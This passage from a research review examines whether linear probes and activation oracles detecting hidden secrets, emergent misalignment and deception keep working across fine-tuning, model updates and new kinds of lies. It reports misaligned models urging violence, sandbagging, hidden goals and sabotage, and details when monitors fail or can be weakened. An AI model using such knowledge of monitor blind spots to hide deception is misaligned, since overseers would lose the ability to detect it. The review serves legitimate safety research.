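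The oracles that failed still contained information about the hidden word. On hint prompts, a linear probe on the "leaf" oracle's own activations identified the word at least 91% of the time at every layer tested. When the researchers removed the oracle's LoRA update from layers 18 to 23, the probability it gave to its own word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They also trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and found that which word an oracle missed depended on the word in its own training. On hint prompts, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 1.1%, compared with 6.0% for the oracle from the original model. The "moon" oracle gave "leaf" 6.9% but lowered "moon" from 32.0% to 14.3%.

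The effect was much weaker elsewhere. When half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, the three success rates on hint prompts were 78%, 73% and 66%. For the strict models trained only on the game, oracles from models with another word succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 37% for oracles from models with the same word.

### Why a constant signal disappears

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot in models that had not been trained to hide anything, the OLMo models from the *Model Organism Lottery* that mention submarines or favour Italian food. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method, but it detected submarines about as well as an oracle trained on a neutral model. An oracle trained on a submarine model showed the opposite pattern. These models talk about their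 quirks more than usual, so the oracles can't have failed because they inherited a reluctance to mention them. An online summary of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* explains the secretive model's result in roughly that way, as a tendency to hide the word that persists through the oracle's training.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose a simpler account, which they present as an intuition and not a proof. The activation on a prompt x is roughly

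```
h(x) = m + s(x)
```

where m is the model's average activation and s(x) depends on the prompt. The oracle's training questions are about the content of x, so the right answers depend on s(x). If the model always carries an Italian-food component, that component is part of m. It is present in every training example and never helps with an answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. An oracle trained on a neutral model has had no such component to ignore. The account also fits the weaker blind spot with mixed data, if ordinary chat makes the word's mark less constant.

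Linear probes have a related but milder limitation, since a constant shift helps a probe trained with checkpoint labels but not one trained on a single model. If an oracle or a probe trained on a single fine-tuned model finds no trace of training, that is weak evidence that none exists.

The oracles trained on models that hid a different word may even have learned to ignore something that all the game-playing models share. With the fixed replies, they named the hidden word only 4% of the time, compared with 68% for the oracle trained on the original model. Fornasiere and colleagues saw a smaller drop of this kind in hidden-word models based on Gemma 2 9B, and suggest that the models' shared secret-keeping behavior may be responsible. The common format of the game data or a general trace of fine-tuning could have the same effect. Training an oracle on a model fine-tuned only on ordinary chat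 would help to separate these explanations. If that oracle also lost the ability to name the hidden words, neither the secrecy nor the game could be the cause.

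## Whether misalignment directions agree across fine-tuning datasets

The hidden-word probes may have transferred because all the models learned the same game from similar conversations. Research on emergent misalignment has varied the fine-tuning data more widely. In emergent misalignment, training on harmful examples in one narrow field makes a model misbehave in unrelated ones. If different datasets produced this effect through the same direction in activation space, a probe fitted on one misaligned model should also work on the others. Some studies have found such a common direction, but it may partly reflect the format of the data, since most of their datasets consist of advice.

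### Misbehaviour that spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then recommended violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for eradicating humans. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and unpopular tastes in music.

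The usual test for misalignment consists of eight open-ended questions. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that nonsense isn't counted.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of these, also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly became more misaligned. A general trace of training therefore explains the behaviour poorly, but it could still be part of the directions researchers extract from misaligned models.

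### Computing and comparing the directions

To find a misalignment direction, researchers run misaligned and aligned answers through the fine-tuned model and subtract the average activations at some layer:

```
v = average h over misaligned answers − average h over aligned answers
```

This difference-of-means probe is fitted on a single model, so any shift that fine-tuning adds equally to all of that model's activations cancels out. Comparing two models' directions therefore can't show whether fine-tuning left the same uniform shift in both.

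The difference also includes whatever the base model already represented, because a model without harmful fine-tuning still processes harmful and harmless text differently. If researchers run the same answers through two fine-tuned versions of one base model, this inherited difference will make the directions similar even if fine-tuning contributed nothing.

Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, or by ablation. Ablation removes the component of each activation that lies along v:

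```
h_new = h − (h·u)u,   where u = v / |v|
```

If two models misbehave by means of the same direction, ablating the first model's direction in the second should make the second misbehave less.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets had directions with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and that a direction from one model could suppress misbehaviour in another. As Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, all the models were low-rank fine-tunes of one checkpoint.

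### Rewriting advice as code

Li, Dai and colleagues challenged the generality of this result in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026). The medical, financial and sports advice datasets all share a format, in which a user asks what to do and the assistant gives a bad answer, so Li and colleagues included other formats. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers. The insecure code direction had a similarity of only −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one.

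Insecure code differs from medical advice in both content and format, so we can't tell from this comparison which one matters. To separate them, Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content. One dataset expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences. In the original version, a user asks the assistant what music it likes, and it answers with a sentence about out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns that same sentence.

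The results for Qwen2.5-32B can be arranged by what changed relative to the medical advice dataset:

| | Same content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversational format | Not reported | 0.80 (aesthetic preferences) |
| Code format | 0.46 (medical advice as code) | −0.12 (aesthetic preferences as code) |

Changing the subject from medicine to music left the directions very similar, but rewriting the medical data as code lowered the similarity to 0.46. Across formats, the directions from the two medical datasets were more similar than those from the medical and aesthetic datasets, so content still had some effect. The comparison doesn't include two models trained on the same medical data with different seeds, so we don't know how much of the drop to 0.46 would have occurred between any two runs.

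This is the cleanest available test for a dataset feature. A probe aligned with the medical direction would lose much of its signal in the medical-code model, even though both models learned from the same bad advice. If the direction represented only misalignment, or only a training effect independent of the data, the format should have mattered much less.

Rewriting the data also changed how often the models gave misaligned answers, and the code format lowered that rate by 52.5% on average. With fewer misaligned answers, their average is noisier, and noise lowers cosine similarity. Suppose the true difference v has a squared length equal to 5% of the total variance of individual answers, and the researchers have ten misaligned answers and many aligned ones. The error in the average then has a squared length of about 10% of the variance, twice that of v. In a space with thousands of dimensions,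 this error is nearly perpendicular to any other direction, so a true similarity of 0.80 would shrink to about 0.80/√3, or 0.46.

Noise could in principle produce the whole drop, as it does with these invented numbers. It is a less plausible explanation for the result with insecure code. The four models that Li and colleagues trained on insecure code, including Olmo, had an average harmfulness score of 27.7 out of 100 on 2,000 ordinary user prompts, so harmful answers weren't especially rare. Noise also pulls similarities towards zero, so it wouldn't normally make them negative at every layer, as they were for the aesthetic preferences written as code.

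### Format and behaviour

The behaviour of misaligned models similarly depends on the data. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the base model's activation on each of 822 test prompts and its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so the correlation is probably weaker for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance.

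In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misbehaviour spread more easily to another subject with the same task than to another task on the same subject. Financial advice is therefore a fairly easy test for a model trained on medical advice, and agreement between the directions found in models trained on each is fairly weak evidence of a general misalignment direction.

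The length of the training answers can produce an effect that looks general. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

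### An ablation that made matters worse

Li and colleagues also ablated directions in Olmo 3.1 32B after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

This result is stronger evidence against a common direction than a low cosine similarity, because it concerns the model's behavior. However, if the medical model made no use of the insecure-code direction, removing it should have changed little, yet the rate more than tripled. The direction may help the medical model behave well, or the ablation may have disturbed the model generally, since it sets the component along the direction to zero even if the original model normally has a large component there. Ablating random directions would show how much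 of the rise such a disturbance could cause, but the published comparison doesn't include this test. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and doesn't test the effect of removing the medical direction from the insecure-code model.

The training settings in the paper's appendix raise another difficulty:

| Setting | Medical model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
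| Method | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Examples | About 5,000 | About 6,000 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |

The medical model therefore processed about 15,000 examples and the insecure-code model about 6,000. This difference may matter because misalignment develops at different rates on the two kinds of data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it appeared early in training on medical data, whereas with code the researchers could stop training after the model had learned the task but before it became misaligned. Part of the difference between the two Olmo directions could come from comparing a late stage of misalignment in the medical model with an early stage in the insecure-code model.

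The appendix does not give the optimiser or the seed. Its table also leaves out the Olmo model trained on financial advice, the models trained on aesthetic preferences and the models trained on rewritten data, so it is unclear whether the format-rewriting test changed only the format.

### Three shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined whether the same parts of the network produce the misalignment direction in different models. They studied attention heads, the units within an attention module that separately gather information from earlier tokens. They fine-tuned three misaligned models from Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

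For each model, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model while the base model read a prompt. A head scored highly if this turned the base model's activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five highest-scoring heads in all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be common to all three. Heads in some layers may be more likely than others to score highly, though, which would make a chance overlap somewhat more likely.

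To test whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five with the output of the same heads in the base model. As a control, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers. Each model gave 16 answers to each of nine prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
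|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent. The top five heads therefore contribute to the misbehaviour, though they account for less of it in the medical model.

The researchers next transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model into another. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones, and calculated what fraction of its own heads' effect the transplanted outputs reproduced. The average fraction ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The heads are thus at least partly interchangeable, which their positions alone could not show.

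As a control, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned another model on harmless medical advice and replaced the three heads they had selected for the misaligned medical model. Its preference between the fixed answers barely moved, from −0.151 to −0.147. This suggests that the intervention doesn't make fine-tuned models favour aligned answers regardless of their training data. But the harmless model had no misalignment to remove. Ranking its heads in the same way would be a more informative control. If the same three ranked highest, they might simply be heads that this kind of fine-tuning changes whatever the data.

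Because the heads work across subjects, these results are evidence against explanations based on features of a particular subject, such as medical vocabulary. They don't distinguish a general representation of misalignment from a feature of the advice format, which all three datasets share. The runs also had the same base model, LoRA settings, learning rate, optimiser (AdamW) and random seed, so a mark that depends on the seed could look general, as with the hidden-word models.

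The directions also agree partly because the researchers computed them from the same answers. All 50 pairs of answers came from the medical model, and running identical text through three closely related models would have produced similar directions in any case. This problem affects the ranking of heads less, because the ranking measures what each fine-tuned model adds to the base model.

### The optimiser remains untested

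Neither study varied the optimiser. AdamW might lead to one solution for advice and another for code, in which case the advice models' directions would agree partly because of how the models were trained. Comparing datasets under a single optimiser can't reveal such an interaction between data and training process.

The closest experiment changed only the learning-rate schedule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for a run that learned the training data equally well but was clearly less misaligned, and found none. This suggests that the misalignment is fairly robust to the schedule, but they didn't compare misalignment directions between schedules.

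### The case for convergence

The best reply for convergence is that a probe can transfer if the directions share a component large enough to separate harmful from harmless answers, even if the rest of each direction depends on the dataset. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this directly in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets, one of insecure code and five of bad advice about medicine, finance, sports, law and security. They then trained a probe on each model to distinguish its harmful answers from its harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the other five models. All 30 transfers worked better than chance, including those to and from the insecure-code model.

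When asked whether they resembled a harmful or a harmless AI system, the medical, financial and sports models nearly always chose the harmful description. The law, security and insecure-code models always chose the harmless one, although they also often gave harmful answers. The medical model's harm direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the law and security models, so models that describe themselves very differently can have similar harm directions.

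However, every model answered the same 350 questions. If some questions tend to draw harmful answers from all the models, a probe could transfer by detecting those questions. It could also rely on the base model's existing representation of harmful text rather than on anything fine-tuning added. Testing the probe on new questions would check the first possibility, and running the same answers through the base model would check the second.

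Nadaf provides evidence that the common component exists before fine-tuning. He ran identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after telling it the speaker was reckless and once after telling it the speaker was careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this for four fields, one of them code, and summarised the differences in each as a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between the fields' subspaces was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

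This structure also affected what the model learned. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing the structure during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the data, so the intervention may have blocked bad behaviour of any kind. All the measurements come from one base model.

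These results suggest that the directions capture the intended concept, or at least a representation of reckless speakers that every fine-tuned model inherits. They are compatible with the low similarities that Li and colleagues found if, compared with advice data, code data push the model less along the inherited direction and add more changes specific to the format.

The fine-tuning method could also explain the disagreement. The studies that support convergence used LoRA, while Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for the models in their appendix. Full fine-tuning leaves more room for changes specific to a dataset, though their medical and financial models suggest that it doesn't prevent agreement. Fine-tuning the same base model on medical advice and on insecure code, using each method for the same number of training steps, would show whether the disagreement comes from the data.

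## A fixed probe when the weights change and when the data change

When Weckauff and colleagues applied a probe from one misaligned model to another, both the weights and the answers differed from those used to train the probe. If such a transfer fails, either change could be the reason. Other experiments change only one. Some update the model but keep the same test prompts, while others keep the model and give the probe a new kind of text to classify.

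### Twelve updates to two models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data in the text, or requests that a model should refuse. Each took as input the activation at the prompt's last token in one of six layers.

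Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, on general instructions, safe behaviour and the removal of personal data. Three more were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA correction added permanently to the weights ("merged"). The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantised model.

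For each probe, Duan used the same held-out prompts before and after the update and calculated

```
ΔAUC = AUROC on the updated model − AUROC on the base model
```

A ΔAUC of −0.05 or worse counted as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure. Probes with an AUROC below 0.75 on the base model were not eligible. Each combination of model, target, update, layer and random training subset made one cell, and there were 2,520 in all:

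| Update | Cells | Median ΔAUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, common 8-bit and 4-bit forms | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation, other weight-only forms | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

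Quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes, and nearly all the probes still worked after it. They often worked less well after fine-tuning. Results were almost identical whether or not the LoRA update was merged into the weights, so the decline came from what the model had learned, not from how the software applied the update.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four per model, so the evidence is weaker than the number of cells makes it look. But Duan retrained the safety adapter with different seeds, and the median ΔAUC varied by at most 0.024. The size of the damage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular run, although the activations could have moved in a different direction each time.

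### Why some targets suffered more

The results also depended heavily on what the probe was looking for:

| Target | Median AUROC on base model | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages combine quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation caused only 16 large drops in total, so more than 80% of the fine-tuning cells for personal data must show a large drop, compared with at most 12% for refusal.

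Part of this gap comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses differences near 1. Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and an update shrinks the distance between the class averages by 20%. The refusal probe's AUROC would fall from 0.993 to about 0.975, but the personal-data probe's would fall from 0.848 to about 0.794, which counts as a large drop.

The scale doesn't fully explain the difference in losses, though. In a follow-up test, the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15, which corresponds to nearly half the distance between the classes. The same proportional loss would have lowered the refusal probes to about 0.9, but their median loss was at most 0.010.

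One of the LoRA fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal data, which may have changed exactly what those probes detect. But the refusal probes still mostly worked after the safety fine-tune, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily stop a probe for it from working.

### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

A uniform shift can't lower the AUROC, so these fine-tunes must have affected some prompts differently from others. They could have erased the information the probe uses, or moved it to a direction the fixed probe doesn't measure.

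Duan first trained new probes on the updated models' activations. Across 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still carried the information in a form that a linear probe could use.

Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Duan next tried a repair that doesn't, called realignment. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the base model and the updated model, and uses the pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that maps the updated activations back to the base ones. There is one matrix for each combination of model, update and layer. If h′(x) is the updated model's activation on a prompt x, the old probe then computes

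```
score = w·(A h′(x)) + b
      = (Aᵀw)·h′(x) + b
```

The second line shows that realignment amounts to replacing the probe's weight vector w with Aᵀw.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, note that Duan doesn't specify how to fit A. They use two standard methods in their own experiments. One is ridge regression, which chooses A to minimise

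```
sum over prompts i of |h_base(x_i) − A h′(x_i)|²  +  λ|A|²
```

where λ discourages large entries in A. The other, orthogonal Procrustes, allows A only to rotate or reflect the activations.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard, but the actual recoveries were much better. The personal-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model, and the harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting A or replaced A with a random rotation, so the signal in the repaired cells had moved but was still there.

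Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested probes on small models trained on artificial stories. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and the probes also failed on models trained from a different seed. In all nine cases, a matrix and an offset fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the original performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of it. Nearly full recovery required changes that also stretched the activations, along 16 to 64 dimensions.

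Dingeto also found cases in which the signal itself disappeared. After training with an objective that pulled each activation towards a simplified reconstruction of itself, newly trained probes failed too. In another experiment, an extra training objective made it easy for probes to tell whether any of 64 chosen words appeared in the text, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning without that objective, new probes reached only 0.79 to 0.81, barely better than on a model never trained with it. Fine-tuning can therefore erase a linear signal, at least one the model learned only because of an extra objective.

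### Probes that survived an update

Duan's results broadly agree with those of Tsatsos where they overlap, despite seeming to conflict. Tsatsos found that fixed probes worked about as well on the successors of four base models. Both used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain similar alarming words. Duan used it for the refusal task, on which the probes were the most stable.

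Tsatsos also explains how a probe can still work after the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotates. If the rotation were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this predicts 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to w.

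Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation was a general effect of this kind of training rather than specific to harmfulness, and it may be a training trace. But the controls don't show whether distillation on other data would rotate the directions in the same way.

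Shire and Kim also found that probes for harmful prompts kept their ranking ability. In 18 main tests comparing successive public releases of models, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Some of these tests used the same source of prompts as Duan's harmfulness task, so the prompts alone can't explain why Duan found so many large drops. Both the updates and the probes differed between the studies. Duan's probes read a single token and were trained on about 600 examples at most, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, trained on 3,200 examples and tuned the regularization strength. How well a probe works after an update may depend on how the researcher built it.

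A probe can fail seriously after an update even if its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. In 10 of the 18 tests, the update at least doubled this false-positive rate, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, the scores fell instead, and the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 74% to 37%.

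Simply shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new average and spread on harmless prompts reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first group.

### The same model, a different kind of lie

In the reverse experiment, the model stays fixed and the probe's data change. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B and released the model's answers. Three of its datasets can be used to test transfer. In "roleplaying", the scenario gives the model a reason to lie. In "insider trading", the model hides an illegal trade. In "sandbagging", it deliberately gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

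On five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on these texts reached an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Each probe also faced the other two datasets, which gave 30 transfer tests. Their average AUROC was only 0.468. The probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging did far worse than guessing:

| Model | AUROC, roleplaying to sandbagging |
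|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. Reversing the sign of the roleplaying probes would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging, but nobody could know to do this without labelled sandbagging examples.

The difference in answer format is the most obvious explanation for the reversed ranking, but it isn't enough alone, because all the sandbagging answers are multiple-choice, while the roleplaying data are free conversations. Sandbagging probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on their own dataset even in the 1B model, which suggests that the texts contain an easy cue.

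A reversal requires a feature that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. For example, a lie in a roleplaying scenario may fit the conversation better than the truth, because the scenario encourages lying. A probe could then learn to detect answers that fit. In sandbagging, the deceptive answer is a wrong one, which fits the question less well than the correct answer, so the probe would score honest answers as more deceptive. This is only a guess, and testing it would require sandbagging data in conversational form.

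The small models also read answers written by the 70B model instead of writing their own, so the probes may have detected how the small models represent another model's lies. The results therefore don't show that the original 70B probes would fail in the same way. The roleplaying data contain only 84 honest dialogues, and all the probes read a layer about a quarter of the way through the network.

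The layer may matter a lot. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, probed the same Llama-3.1-8B model near the middle of the network and left out ambiguous answers. Their roleplaying probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, so it transferred poorly but didn't reverse. It scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two versions of the insider-trading data.

Yoo and Skapars also checked whether the roleplaying activations contained anything that would transfer. They found the top 100 principal components, the directions along which these activations varied most. A probe trained on labelled sandbagging examples using only these components reached 0.869, so the components did contain information that transfers to sandbagging.

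They then trained probes on roleplaying labels again, using only a few of the components, which they chose with labelled examples from the target dataset. With about 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. Probes trained on the roleplaying data could therefore use features that transfer, but without the restriction they relied more on features that didn't. When a language model instead picked components by their apparent meaning, without any target labels, the AUROC on sandbagging rose only to 0.662, but on one of the insider-trading sets it rose from 0.706 to 0.881.

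Fine-tuning can strengthen such a preference. In a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* trained a deception probe on roleplaying examples, froze it, and then fine-tuned the model to make the probe more accurate. The probe improved on held-out roleplaying examples but got worse on other kinds of deception. A smaller LoRA rank reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Since the probe was fixed, the fine-tuning must have made the model's activations fit features specific to the roleplaying data.

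### More topics, more data and more kinds of lie

A new topic can be too easy a test for a probe. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about others, such as science. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But *Rift* used the same template to elicit lies about every subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template.

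Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers from open models that covers several kinds of lie, is a harder test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used it to train small neural-network probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The training examples came from models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of this kind but only 0.67 on other kinds of lie. They were close to chance when the model chose a wrong answer because the user had harmful intentions.

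The probes may have partly detected the instruction to lie. The probes didn't receive the instruction's text, but the model had processed it before answering, so it could have affected the activations. In Llama, the probes transferred best to a game whose instructions can also tell the model to lie, which fits this explanation.

Collecting more of the same data didn't solve the problem. Beyond about 560 examples, the average AUROC on new kinds of lie fell slightly, while it kept rising on the kind used for training. The probe seems to have learned more about that setting from the extra examples.

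Off-policy data, meaning lies that the tested model didn't produce itself, may be to blame. Kirch and colleagues compared ways of generating training data for probes of eight behaviours, and deception probes lost the most performance when the subject area changed. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), Kirch and colleagues found that the generation method mattered most for behaviours defined by intent. They also concluded that closing the gap between subject areas might require much more diverse training data.

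Anthropic's lie-detector experiments suggest that training a detector on a model's own lies isn't enough either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings. Their detectors were whole language models, not probes: they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether the assistant had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75.

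Transfer mostly followed surface similarity. A detector trained on cases where the model denied being able to make text drawings also recognised deliberately bad chess moves, which likewise involve pretending to lack an ability. But training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Some labels may have been wrong, since a check by another language model changed about a quarter of them. A model that plays a character may not believe it is lying, and a model that changes its answer to agree with the user may simply be unsure.

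This problem is worse for some concepts than for others. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on other kinds. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether the model had followed an instruction. Within a single kind of conversation, all three concepts were about equally easy to learn. Instruction-following transferred worst because what a probe learned from one kind of failure, such as an unjustified refusal, was less useful for detecting another.

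The best evidence that deception probes can generalise comes from training them on much more varied data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 163,016 transcripts that FAR.AI, a research organisation, built from 28 families of falsehoods. Many transcripts follow an honest or dishonest answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the set includes both an honest and a dishonest reply to that question. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognising the word "yes" or detecting that the first answer was a lie.

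Probes trained on these data detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and their performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. They also worked on most of eight model organisms that denied having a hidden goal, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism, so this again shows that a training method transfers, not that a fitted probe does. Many of their probes were also more complex than linear probes. Still, the contrast with Goyal and colleagues suggests that adding new kinds of lie helps more than adding more examples of the same kind.

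### Three causes of failed transfer

When a fixed probe fails, the signal may be absent, it may have moved, or the probe may have relied on a shortcut in its training data. A few comparisons can usually tell these apart:

| Cause | Old probe on the original model | New probe trained where the old one failed | Old probe after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal absent | Works on the old data | Fails | Fails |
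| Signal moved | Works on the old and new data | Works | Works |
| Shortcut in the data | Works on the old data, fails on the new | Works | Still fails on the new data |

To test whether the signal is absent, researchers can train a new probe on labels from the condition where the old one failed. If the new probe also fails, they should try other layers and more flexible probes before concluding that the information is gone, because a linear probe at one layer can miss it. The signal may also never have existed. Hopkins and colleagues describe models that chose a wrong answer because a star marked it, then gave another reason. If the model has no record of why it chose that answer, no probe can detect that the explanation is false.

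If a new probe succeeds and realignment restores the old one, fine-tuning has probably moved the signal. Duan's fine-tunes fit this pattern. The test needs the shuffled pairs as a control, and the prompts used to fit A should not appear in the evaluation.

Researchers can test for a shortcut by running the new data through the original model. If the old probe fails there too, the change in weights can't be the cause. They can then change the suspected cue while keeping the label the same, for instance by rewriting multiple-choice lies as conversation.

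A new probe may work on the new data even if the model doesn't represent the intended concept, because the new data may contain their own shortcut. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the words helps to check for this. On XSTest, Tsatsos found that such a classifier scored 0.728, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On a different set of prompts, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe only 0.669, so that probe may have added little to what the words alone could predict.

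Realignment can't fix a probe that relies on a shortcut, because the matrix A makes the old probe give roughly the same scores on the updated model as on the base model, including its mistakes. If the probe detected the style of roleplaying answers before the update, it will still detect that style afterwards, and its AUROC on the original test set will look fully restored.

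## Held-out designs that separate the explanations

Realignment preserves whatever a probe originally detected, so it can repair the probe without showing what that was. To find out, researchers need to test the probe on models that match the model it was trained on in some parts of their setup and differ in others.

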